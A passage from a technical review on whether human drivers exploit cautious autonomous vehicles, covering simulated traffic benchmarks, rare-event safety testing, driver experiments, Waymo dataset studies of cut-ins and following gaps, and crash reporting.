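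A low collision count does not prove that the simulated drivers react like human ones. The recordings don't show how the real drivers would have reacted if the AV had taken the other path, so the benchmark can check only whether the simulated drivers avoided a crash, stayed on the road and moved in a physically possible way. A model would score very well on these checks even if it repeated IDM's main fault, which is that every driver always notices the AV and gives way.

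Collision rates for the same traffic model can also differ widely between studies. Traffic in *nuPlan-R* follows the design of an earlier model, Nexus. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Nexus traffic had a collision rate with the tested car of 1.75%. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports Nexus rates of 34.5% with a rule-based planner and 38.3% with a learned one, compared with 10.5% and 13.1% for its own traffic model. The gap between the two studies probably reflects differences in scenes, setup or counting as well as in the planners, and is a reason to distrust any single collision rate for a traffic model.

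SMART won the challenge in 2024. But when Distelzweig and colleagues used it to drive the tested car among IDM traffic in their interactive scenes, it had at-fault collisions in 14.3% of the scenes and reached its destination in only 34%.

### Searching for dangerous situations

Even realistic traffic is an inefficient test, because most of it is uneventful. If an AV crashes once in a million encounters, engineers would have to simulate millions to see a few crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations more often. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the training removed the long stretches in which everyone behaved as expected and kept the moments that required action, such as another driver running a red light. The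 researchers tested a real vehicle on a track among simulated vehicles and found that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Making danger more common would normally exaggerate the crash rate, so the result needs a correction. The standard one weights each crash by how likely the situation is on the road compared with the test:

crash rate = (1/n) × Σ (p_i / q_i)

The sum runs over the crashes in n test encounters. For each crash, p_i is the probability of that encounter in ordinary traffic and q_i is its probability in the test.

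In a hypothetical example, a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter in 10,000 on the road and in one in 10 in the test, so each crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.001. If 1,000 test encounters include 5 such crashes, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 5 crashes per million encounters, compared with an uncorrected 5 per thousand. Without the extra cut-ins, engineers would need about a million encounters to see five crashes.

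This correction makes the estimate unbiased for the traffic that supplied the probabilities. If those probabilities come from traffic without AVs, and drivers cut in front of AVs three times as often as they cut in front of human drivers, the true figure in this example is 15 per million, and more simulation cannot reveal the error.

#### Newer methods

Much of the work in 2026 is on making dangerous situations more believable. A simulated car that swerves into the AV at the last moment can make any policy fail, and engineers learn nothing from it. *SaFeR* (2026) limits the attacking vehicle to movements that are likely under a model of ordinary traffic. *KG-ASG* (2026) first chooses a plausible type of collision and the vehicles involved, then generates their paths. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes where the encounter begins instead of how the drivers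 behave, so danger can arise without any driver trying to cause it.

The attacks also have to adapt to the planner. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), an attacking vehicle responds to the tested car as the scene unfolds, so the test can work with any planner without access to its internals. A person chooses which vehicle attacks, and IDM drives the other cars. The planner may therefore face one difficult vehicle among others that brake for any vehicle ahead of them.

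Other researchers use language models to design the tests. In *AGENTS-LLM*, Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave the models written instructions to add obstacles such as parked cars, roadworks and jaywalkers to recorded scenes. On 50 scenes that experts had already modified by hand, the best model, GPT-4o, made 5 errors with the simplest method, while two smaller models made 15 and 16. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones probably make fewer errors. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft formal specifications of dangerous scenarios, in a notation for conditions that must hold over time.

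These methods can find more weaknesses than engineers would think of, and some developers also use the attacks for training. But a method can be very good at finding failures without estimating how often the situations that cause them occur, and Feng and colleagues' correction requires that estimate.

### From a failure rate in chosen scenes to the road

An AV's failure rate on the road is

Σ (how often situation k occurs) × (how often the AV fails in situation k)

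A test with chosen scenes measures only the second factor, and only for the drivers that the traffic model can imitate. In BehaviorBench, the same self-play planner had at-fault collisions in 4.0% of interactive scenes and 1.4% of random scenes with IDM traffic. With replayed traffic, it had them in 21.2% of interactive scenes and 9.5% of random ones.

Even the lowest of these collision rates, 1.4%, would be an absurd prediction for a real AV. The scenes last about nine seconds, so that rate would mean an at-fault collision roughly every 11 minutes. The planner is a research program that nobody proposes to put on a road, and the dataset consists of selected stretches of driving, so its "random" scenes are not a random sample of traffic.

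A perfect result would also be limited evidence. If an AV has no failures in 1,000 independent scenes, its true failure rate in scenes of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Chosen scenes are much better for finding faults and checking whether a new version has fixed them. But a version that does better in these scenes may still crash more often on the road. Suppose that close cut-ins make up one merge in 1,000. The old version of a policy crashes in 2% of them and in 0.001% of ordinary merges, while the new version crashes in 1% of close cut-ins and 0.003% of ordinary merges. A test made up of close cut-ins would show the crash rate falling by half, even though the rate on the road would rise from about 30 crashes per million merges to about 40.

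To do this calculation for a real AV, engineers need road data on how often people cut in closely in front of it.

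## Experiments and surveys with human drivers

Road data can show how often drivers cut in closely in front of an AV, but not easily why. A driver may do so because the car is an AV or because it leaves a lot of room. Experiments can separate these reasons because researchers control what drivers see and what they are told.

An AV's label, appearance and driving style could each change how people drive near it. The label is a driver's knowledge that software is driving the car, together with their beliefs about such software. Drivers can recognize an AV by its appearance, such as sensors on the roof. Its driving style, such as leaving a long gap in front, can affect even people who don't know it is an AV. Engineers need to know which of these matters, because hiding the sensors might stop people from taking advantage of a car they know is an AV, but it wouldn't change a driving style that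 leaves room to cut in.

### The same driving under a different label

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the British transport research company TRL, describes a simulator trial in which 60 people each made ten short drives. In four of the drives, participants waited at a give-way line while 20 cars passed at 20 mph, and chose a gap to cross through. The gaps grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. AVs made up either 20% or 80% of the traffic and had a roof sensor, more conspicuous in some drives than in others. Participants had read that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic laws, but all the cars behaved identically, so only the AVs' label and appearance could affect which gap participants chose.

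Participants crossed through gaps averaging 4.42 seconds when most of the traffic was automated and 4.62 seconds when most of it was not, a difference of less than 2 metres at 20 mph. But they did not accept smaller gaps in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars. They also did not seek out AVs, which were 82% of the cars they pulled out in front of when AVs made up 80% of the traffic, and 18% when AVs made up 20%. The more conspicuous sensors had no significant effect on the gaps.

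If people took smaller gaps because they expected AVs to brake, the gaps should have been smaller in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars. Perhaps people were more relaxed about the whole junction when most of the traffic was AVs. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and TRL tested many outcomes. But the comparison between AVs and human-driven cars was also weak, because participants chose their own gaps and in each drive only about a fifth of those who crossed did so in front of the less common type of car.

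In the other six drives, participants could overtake a slow car by pulling out between two cars in the next lane. They did so in 9 of 120 drives when the car behind the space was human-driven, 15 of 120 when it was a less conspicuous AV, and 21 of 120 when it was a conspicuous one. We would expect this pattern if drivers were exploiting AVs, but TRL considered the numbers too small to test, and four people made 19 of the 45 moves.

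One of those four pulled out in front of every AV and none of the human-driven cars. He said the AVs dropped back when he pulled out. TRL had programmed the human-driven cars to drop back too, but he had no way of finding that out without pulling out in front of one.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, used a real car on a quiet Dutch road, with the same professional driver every time. To make the car look like an AV, the researchers added a dummy laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low. Each of the 18 participants, all men, sat in his own parked car as the test car approached at 40 km/h. For safety, participants did not pull out but lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have done so.

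The participants indicated significantly smaller gaps for the supposed AV than for the same car without the disguise. Halfway through the AV runs, some participants read a note saying that the AV avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap in front of it then fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, or by about 14 metres at that speed. The others read that the AV could miss changes around it, and their average changed little, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only eight or nine people and the groups' averages already differed by about two seconds before anyone read a note.

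The participants also overtook the test car. Those who had read the favourable note pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the AV, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without a note. When they followed the AV, however, they kept about the same distance as behind the human-driven car. Soni and colleagues point out that the car behind has to keep a safe distance. So the participants took more risk only where they could leave the AV to deal with it, which fits exploitation better than a general feeling of ease around AVs. But they also knew that somebody in the AV could take over, and they said this reassured them.

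Drivers' existing beliefs about AVs may matter as much as what a researcher tells them. Soni and colleagues summarise a Chinese field test with only ten drivers. Those who believed in AVs followed them more closely than they followed human-driven cars, sceptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers showed no difference.

### When the AV also drives differently

Cautious driving might provoke people as well as tempt them. For *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to recruit 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. The drivers watched recordings from a driving simulator and imagined themselves at the wheel. In the first six scenes, they followed either a purple car, which they knew was an AV, or a blue human-driven one. The AV was more hesitant, for example waiting three seconds after a traffic light turned green, while the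 human-driven car set off at once.

The odds that participants wanted to do something other than follow, such as overtake or honk, were 4.64 times as high behind the AV. The effect is large, but a human driver who waited three seconds at a green light might well get the same reaction. Engineers could make the AV set off sooner to satisfy impatient drivers, but that would not deter drivers who cut in because they expect it to brake.

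Four more scenes tested whether participants would take advantage of the AV. In one, they wanted to turn left across the path of an approaching car. Each video stopped before the other car had shown what it would do, and participants chose whether to go or wait. Among aggressive drivers, the odds of going were 2.64 times as high with an AV as with a human driver (p = 0.04). An aggressive driver who would go half the time in front of a human driver would therefore go about 73% of the time in front of an AV.

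Ma and Zhang conclude that aggressive drivers are more likely to take advantage of AVs than of human-driven cars, and that moderate and defensive drivers are not. Their evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The type of vehicle had no significant effect across all 36 participants, and a direct test found no significant difference in its effect between the groups (p = 0.34). An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ. The scoring also counted choices as bold too easily. In one scene, the approaching car was 662 feet away at 45 mph, or about ten seconds, so turning in front of it would hardly count as taking advantage.

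These were also only statements about what people would do, and may be a poor guide to what they would do in a hurry. Ma and Zhang cite a German simulator study in which drivers under time pressure merged into smaller gaps in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars. The study found no significant evidence of this when drivers had time to spare. Some of TRL's participants likewise said they would pull out in front of an AV if rushed.

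A Swedish experiment shows that road layout can matter. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, 2022) had 18 people drive on a simulated three-lane motorway in a moving simulator. Participants started on either the slip road or the main carriageway, among either red AVs or black human-driven cars, and knew what the colours meant. The AVs kept to the speed limit, left longer gaps and changed lanes less readily.

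| Starting point | Average gap among human-driven cars | Average gap among AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Slip road | 2.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Main carriageway | 3.0 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The table shows the gaps participants left to the car in front. The AVs had the same label, colour and driving style in both places, but the average gap changed in opposite directions. Some participants left more room among AVs and others left less, wherever they started.

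The researchers found a significant difference in following gap in 34 of 36 comparisons between drives by the same person. However, two drives in identical traffic might also have differed significantly. Each moment of a drive closely resembles the one before, which makes almost any two drives look different in such a test. Participants also drove each combination only once, so there were no repeat drives to compare.

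The shorter gap from the slip road is also not clear evidence of exploitation, because it was the distance drivers kept behind another car, and following an AV closely does not force it to give way. The AVs' longer gaps may have given people room to merge, after which they stayed close to the car in front.

### Changing only the driving style

If people react to driving style, an AV could change their behaviour without a new label or look. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 50 drivers in virtual reality met an AV at a crossroads with yield signs. The AV matched the driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the AV always yielded, another never yielded, and a third responded to the driver's actions using a neural network trained on encounters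 between human drivers.

The researchers counted who entered the crossroads first. Combining their counts gives the share of trials in which the human did:

| AV's behaviour | Driver had priority | AV had priority | Priority unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yielded | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Responded to the driver | 69% | 45% | 60% |
| Always yielded | 81% | 72% | 73% |

Priority strongly affected whether drivers went first when the AV was responsive, but had much less effect when the AV always yielded. Drivers usually went ahead of the always-yielding AV even when it was the AV's turn. They may have done so because the AV had stopped and someone had to go, rather than to exploit it. In about a quarter of all trials, the driver let even this AV go first.

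Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a response map, a formula that predicts how hard the driver accelerates or brakes from where both vehicles have been:

u = w_h · x_h + w_av · x_av + b

Here u runs from −1 for full braking to +1 for full acceleration. The lists x_h and x_av contain the positions of the human's car and the AV over a three-second period that ends half a second before the present, to allow for the driver's reaction time. The weights w_h and w_av and the constant b are the values that minimise the squared error. An engineer can then change the AV's position in the formula by a few metres and see how the predicted response changes.

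The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of scenario, AV type and who went first, wherever they had enough trials. In one scenario where the AV went first, drivers braked as the yielding and responsive AVs came close, but accelerated behind the one that never yielded, because it was soon out of the way. Where priority was unclear, drivers accelerated earlier with the yielding AV than with the other two.

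These differences are plausible, but the maps are weaker evidence than the counts. All 31 maps had a mean squared error below 1, out of a possible 4, but a formula that always predicted no acceleration or braking would also have an error of at most 1. The maps are also linear, so if moving the AV a metre one way increases the predicted braking, moving it a metre the other way must reduce it. But a real driver may brake for an AV that is close on either side.

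Sorting the trials by who went first creates another problem. Where priority was unclear, the AV that never yielded went first in 47 of 50 trials, and the one that always yielded went first in only 13 of 49. In those 13, the driver turned down a chance to go, so the results may reflect the driver's hesitancy more than the AV. The experiment also had no human-driven car for comparison, so it cannot show whether the label mattered.

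Scarì and colleagues compared human drivers with an AV that used a version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which predicts how drivers will react to the AV. Twenty people, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and practised merging on a motorway. They believed they were always driving with each other, but in half of the trials the other car was the AV.

Participants on the slip road merged ahead of the AV less often than ahead of a human driver (p = 0.024). They also looked longer at the AV and, using buttons on the steering wheel, reported feeling safe less often after merging with it. Of the 14 collisions, 11 involved the AV. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the AV was as safe as a human driver. The researchers also excluded the collisions from the rest of their analysis, which removed the worst encounters.

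The AVs had their own colours, and 13 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Many found the AVs hard to read, and some called them aggressive. Seven described holding back in response, and five described taking the initiative. One of the five overtook to avoid being affected by the AV's changes of speed. This driver acted out of distrust, although to an observer it would look like taking advantage of a cautious car.

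Most participants were students and researchers at a technical university. The simulated cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on the other car. The experiment shows that driving style alone can unsettle people, but it does not test whether they would exploit an AV that always gives way, because the simulated AV was not especially cautious.

### Recognising an AV and knowing how it drives

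Drivers can exploit a cautious AV most easily if they recognise it and know how it drives. In *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles...*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) varied recognisability and driving style separately. In a simulator, 95 people drove on faster roads among AVs and human-driven cars, then had to pull out at three junctions. Different groups met AVs with different driving styles.

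The AVs that the researchers called aggressive were aggressive only compared with the defensive ones. They kept to the speed limit and aimed to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, the longest following gap that any of the simulated human drivers aimed for. The defensive AVs aimed for 3.5 seconds. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) use data from the same experiment in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* and call the aggressive AVs "less defensive".

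When participants could recognise the AVs, they required larger gaps to pull out in front of aggressive AVs than in front of defensive ones. The gaps they required in front of human-driven cars did not depend on which kind of AV was in the traffic. They had apparently learned how the AVs drove and applied that knowledge only to cars they recognised as AVs. When the AVs looked like every other car, participants instead required smaller gaps in traffic with aggressive AVs than in traffic with defensive ones, perhaps because they took the closer driving around them as normal.

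This is the best evidence here that an AV's caution can encourage people to pull out, because participants experienced the AVs' driving style instead of just reading about it. It also suggests that people would give a slightly more assertive AV more room, as long as they could recognise it. However, the study compared different groups of people, so some of the difference could come from who was in each group.

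Reddy, Raju and colleagues put the measured behaviour into a traffic simulation of a junction. Simulations that assumed people drive the same way around AVs as around each other underestimated delays on the side road by up to 75%. The longer delays suggest that drivers were not simply taking advantage of AVs, which would probably have let them leave the side road faster.

### Whether drivers will exploit cautious vehicles

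These experiments modestly support the game-theoretic prediction that people will exploit cautious AVs. Some drivers accept smaller gaps in front of a car they believe is a careful AV. The differences range from nothing measurable to about a second, and many people become more careful instead.

The experiments could easily have missed a minority who exploit AVs routinely. If 2% of drivers did so, an AV that negotiated with 500 drivers a day would meet about ten of them, but a random sample of 18 drivers would include none about 70% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 30% of the time. Volunteers are probably less likely than the average driver to exploit AVs. TRL's participants described themselves as patient and careful, and most of the men in the Dutch field test had advanced degrees.

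Most participants also had little time to learn and little to gain. Each TRL drive lasted only a minute or two, and participants had no real reason to hurry. In the online bridge game by Cooper and colleagues, people played repeatedly for money and kept pushing in on an AV that always backed off, but the payments were small and nobody was in danger.

Short experiments can also exaggerate the effect. Someone who has just read that AVs avoid risks may act on that information, or try to do what the researchers seem to expect, whereas a commuter may stop noticing AVs after a month. Mistakes in a simulator also injure nobody. This lack of danger matters less when comparing AVs with human-driven cars, because both are equally harmless there. On a real road, however, a driver has to be willing to risk a crash if the AV doesn't brake. In the Dutch field test, participants indicated the gaps they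 would accept with just a hand signal, so they took that risk only when they pulled back in after overtaking.

Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers in everyday traffic cut in more closely in front of Waymo's vehicles, but they caution that the longer gaps these vehicles leave may partly explain the difference.

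## How drivers behave near autonomous vehicles on public roads

Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings of ordinary traffic. The drivers were making real trips and could crash, and they had not volunteered for an experiment or read a note about how careful AVs are. AVs collect such data constantly because their sensors must track the vehicles around them, and some companies have published part of it. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, contains 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each from several American cities.

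### What an AV's recordings leave out

An AV records only the drivers who come near it, on the roads where its operator sends it. A driver who dislikes being behind an AV can change lanes and so drop out of the data on how people follow AVs. The human-driven cars that researchers use for comparison are also near an AV, so they may not represent traffic on roads without any. A 20-second recording is also far too short to show whether a commuter who meets AVs every day gradually learns that they brake.

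Waymo selected the clips for their interactions and then processed them. Its software estimated each vehicle's position at each moment from sensor data recorded before and after it. This smooths the tracks, but it can also remove sudden braking. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares the dataset with video from a helicopter that followed driverless taxis around Phoenix in January 2023. Short headways and abrupt braking were rarer in the dataset than in the video. Some of the difference may come from the place and date, since the dataset covers several cities and its AVs ran software from before 2021. Still, a model fitted only to this dataset would probably make traffic look calmer than it was in Phoenix.

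### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's vehicles

Alhuraish and colleagues searched for cut-ins in 25,906 nine-second clips in which the AV kept moving at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds. Their program counted a cut-in when a car moved from the next lane into the space in front of another vehicle and was no more than 25 metres ahead of it when it crossed. It found 706 cut-ins in front of the AV and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of the AV. The researchers call the comparison paired because both groups come from the same clips, but they did not match individual cut-ins.

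The median gap, measured from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind it, was 7.58 metres in front of the AV (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 7.80) and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars (9.14 to 9.99). If the two samples are independent, the difference of 1.99 metres is uncertain by about half a metre either way. But the groups overlap a lot. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the one in front of the AV would have the smaller gap only about 57% of the time.

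| Gap when the car crossed over | In front of the AV | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The drivers who cut in front of the AV were also going faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. Speed does not explain the difference in distance, because among cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median distances were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. Traffic density might explain it, because the comparison cars could be up to 75 metres away, in busier or quieter traffic.

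Alhuraish and colleagues report that the speed difference between the two vehicles was 6.9 km/h at cut-ins in front of the AV and 3.8 km/h at other cut-ins. They call this a higher closing speed and see it as a sign of exploitation. But by their own definition, the car cutting in was faster than the AV and so was pulling away from it, which makes a small gap less dangerous.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. The median smallest distance during a lane change in front of the AV was 12.10 metres, although the smallest distance in a manoeuvre cannot be larger than the distance at any one moment of it. The median lane change also took only 0.6 seconds, just above the program's half-second minimum. The program measured sideways movement relative to the AV's heading, so a car on a bend could appear to be changing lanes. This error would be larger for cars further from the AV, which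 are mostly in the comparison group. The finding that people leave less room in front of AVs is plausible, but the figure of two metres needs an independent check.

The 706 cut-ins come from about 65 hours of clips, or roughly 11 an hour, but Waymo selected clips with interactions, so this rate is no guide to ordinary driving. Each clip has one AV and often many other cars, so the larger number of cut-ins in front of human-driven cars does not mean that people avoid AVs.

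### Gentle and abrupt lane changes

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same dataset to study how people change lanes and how the driver behind responds. They found 7,636 lane changes with tracked vehicles both ahead and behind, and used a clustering program to sort the lane-changers into two groups with similar movements. One group took an average of 4.6 seconds to move over, compared with 3.6 for the other, and moved sideways more slowly. The researchers labelled this group cooperative. They also sorted the vehicles behind this way, and the cooperative group there braked harder and slowed by an average of 5 metres per second.

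The AVs were more cooperative than human drivers in both roles. The paper's counts also show how people treated the AVs:

| Human driver's behaviour | Towards an AV | Towards a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes gently in front of it | 61.4% of 1,706 | 56.9% of 5,397 |
| Slowed when it changed lanes in front | 32.5% of 533 | 25.5% of 5,397 |

Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce if the lane changes were independent. They are compatible with smaller gaps in front of AVs, because the clustering did not use gap size. A driver who expects the AV to leave a gap open can move into a short one without hurrying.

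The second row is weaker evidence that people make room for AVs, because a driver who slows by 5 metres per second may be stopping for a red light or a queue rather than letting the AV in.

Chung and colleagues also used the data to estimate how much each driver would gain by cooperating or not. In some encounters, cooperating would benefit both drivers but at least one had a reason not to. These social dilemmas made up about 4% of encounters for the lane-changers and 11% for the drivers behind. Very few of them were games of chicken, with 4 among the 7,636 encounters for the lane-changers and 54 for the drivers behind. This is not strong evidence against using chicken to model a driver who pushes in on an AV, because the data include only successful lane changes and so leave out encounters in which the driver behind refused to make room.

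The researchers then simulated vehicles that copied more successful neighbours, and cooperation increased over time in every setting they tried. But the estimates of each vehicle's gains stayed fixed, so drivers could not learn from repeated encounters that an AV always brakes. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

### Driving behind an AV

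Earlier studies mostly looked at how closely people follow AVs. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) ran a test with three cars in a line. A person drove the last car behind either a human-driven car or an automated Chevy Bolt, and kept a shorter headway behind the Bolt.

In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud looked for the same pattern in recordings from 23 Lyft AVs that drove a fixed route in Palo Alto in 2019 and 2020. They found that drivers kept shorter and less variable headways behind the AVs. However, many of the human-driven cars they used for comparison were recorded in 2005 and 2006, some on motorways, while the AVs were all in the right-hand lane of city streets.

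The size of the difference they report is also unclear. They give a median headway of 1.38 seconds behind AVs and 2.48 seconds behind other cars, but means of 0.41 and 0.85 seconds. These figures cannot all be right, because half of all headways are at least as long as the median, so the mean must be at least half the median.

Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, used Waymo's data from straight stretches of highway. They extracted 264 cases of a person following an AV and 1,376 of a person following another human driver, each at least 15 seconds long. Most drivers fell into two groups:

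| Following style | Headway behind an AV | Headway behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 seconds (89 drivers) | 2.69 seconds (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 seconds (112 drivers) | 1.98 seconds (358 drivers) |
| Both groups together | 2.46 seconds | 2.48 seconds |

The last row is a weighted average of the other two. Within each style, drivers stayed slightly further behind AVs, but aggressive drivers made up a larger share of those behind AVs, so the overall averages are almost equal. The researchers sorted the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean quite the same thing in both columns. The table also leaves out drivers who fitted neither style, including 63 of the 264 behind AVs. An average can therefore depend heavily on which drivers follow the AV and which ones the researchers include.

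#### Whether people drive more steadily behind AVs

Most of these studies report shorter headways behind AVs, but accounts conflict on whether people drive more steadily there. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Waymo data by Wen and others as finding higher volatility, or larger fluctuations in driving, behind AVs. *MetaFollower* (2024) describes a study of the same kind of data that found lower volatility, as does *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), a review of such research. Figures published by Wen, Jian and He in 2023 support the finding of lower volatility. In the non-aggressive group, the standard deviation of speed was about 1.0 metre per second behind AVs and 1.3 behind human drivers. In the aggressive group, it was 1.8 and 2.0.

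The staged test with the Bolt has led to the same disagreement. Alhuraish and colleagues say the test found more variable speeds behind the AV, while Chung and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same data that found drivers became more predictable.

Drivers seem more likely to show lower volatility when following an AV, at least in the Waymo data. But people usually drive steadily behind any steady car, so this finding is weak evidence of what they think of AVs.

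### Why the gaps might be smaller

A driver who leaves a small gap in front of an AV may be exploiting the AV, or may just trust it to detect their car. The AV's steady speed could also make a small gap easier to judge, or the AV may leave openings of a convenient size.

The last possibility could produce the pattern of gaps at cut-ins even if nobody treated AVs differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AV always leaves 20 metres in front of it. A 5-metre car that cuts into the middle of this opening has 7.5 metres behind it. Human drivers leave more varied openings, so the same car might have 4 metres behind it in a 13-metre opening and 12 metres in a 29-metre one. Gaps in front of the AV would then cluster between 5 and 10 metres, with fewer very small or large gaps, as in the Waymo data. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* that Waymo's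 AVs kept safer distances than human drivers did, which supports part of this explanation.

Very small gaps were rarer in front of AVs, but they should be more common if many drivers were exploiting AVs. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's braking prevents such gaps. This could happen if the AV starts to slow as soon as a car drifts towards its lane.

Exploitation is an even less likely reason for following an AV closely, because the driver behind gains nothing from the AV's tendency to brake. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested other explanations for the shorter headways in Lyft's data and found that three differences between the comparison groups contributed: the traffic situations in which cars followed each other, how the lead vehicles typically drove, and how much their driving varied. Some of what earlier researchers had attributed to changed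 driver behaviour therefore came from an uneven comparison.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same driving software on public roads in cars with conspicuous sensors and in cars that look ordinary. Any difference in how people drove around them would come from what people believe about AVs. Researchers could also compare the software-driven cars with human-driven cars carrying the same sensors, which would show the effect of the AV's driving style.

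Alhuraish and colleagues counted only the openings that drivers took, so researchers would also need to record the ones that drivers passed up. With both counts, they could compare how often people take a 20-metre opening at 50 km/h in front of an AV and in front of a human driver. Existing recordings might be enough, since they include drivers who stayed in their lane.

Trust would still be hard to distinguish from exploitation. If people take smaller gaps only where the AV has to make room, as they did in the small field test by Soni and colleagues, that may be a sign of exploitation.

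### What two metres means for braking

Suppose a car cuts in front of an AV, both are travelling at 51.7 km/h (14.4 metres per second), and the car then brakes to a stop. If the AV brakes equally hard after a delay of t seconds, both need the same distance to stop once they start braking. During the delay, however, the AV uses up 14.4 × t metres of the gap. It avoids a collision only if

t < gap / speed

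The AV has 0.67 seconds to start braking with a gap of 9.57 metres, and 0.53 seconds with a gap of 7.58 metres. An AV that needs 0.3 seconds to start braking would stop in time in both cases, while a person who needs one second would crash in both.

This example is severe because drivers who cut in front of Waymo's AVs were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the AV and would need longer to stop. With that speed difference, and both vehicles braking at 6 metres per second squared, the AV has about 0.95 seconds to start braking with the smaller gap and 1.11 seconds with the larger one.

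A cut-in is more dangerous if the driver slows down just afterwards. In one cut-in that Alhuraish and colleagues reconstruct, the car was 7.6 metres ahead of the AV when it changed lanes. The driver then braked, and the gap shrank to 5 metres while the AV was still going 4.4 metres per second faster. At that rate, the AV would have hit the car in 1.1 seconds. If the car had slowed no further, the AV could have avoided it by braking fairly gently, at about 2 metres per second squared. Three seconds later, the gap was 5.5 metres and the speeds were about equal.

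### Learning from the AV's own logs

An AV's own logs are better than recordings of human traffic for predicting what people will do around it, because they include anything people do differently near AVs. The logs are less reliable as examples to copy. A policy trained to imitate every driver in them might learn to pull in 7.6 metres ahead of other vehicles. People chose that gap in front of an AV that was likely to notice them and brake, but the policy might leave the same gap in front of someone looking at a phone. Engineers can reduce this risk by labelling each example with the type of vehicle that was behind.

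An AV's logs also contain only the merges it attempted. Suppose half of all drivers would make room for a merging AV, but the AV goes only when the driver behind has clearly dropped back, and 95% of those drivers let it in. A policy trained on this 95% success rate without accounting for whether the driver behind had dropped back would pull out far too often. Including abandoned merges would help, but they still would not show what the driver behind would have done if the AV had gone.

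Smoothing a recording uses later sensor data to estimate where a car was at each moment, which an AV cannot do on the road. A policy trained on smoothed tracks may therefore rely on clearer information than it will get, and its training data will contain too few examples of sudden braking.

Each log also reflects the software that was driving at the time, so cut-ins recorded before an update may be a less reliable guide to how people will drive near the AV afterward. But updates can also help companies find out why people drive as they do near AVs, because an update changes how the AV drives without changing how it looks. If drivers cut in at different distances after an update, on the same roads and in similar traffic, the change in the AV's driving style is a likely reason.

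## Crash records and incident reports

Researchers use crash reports to work out how often AVs crash, because most close cut-ins end without contact and recordings of ordinary traffic are therefore little help. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes if an AV's software was driving within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies do not have to publish their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the best evidence is about Waymo.

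### Crash rates of driverless vehicles

Crashes per mile alone do not give a fair comparison between AVs and human drivers, because their crashes are not reported in the same way. Until 2025, AV companies had to report contacts as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the AV reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of those 159 crashes, in about 50 million miles.

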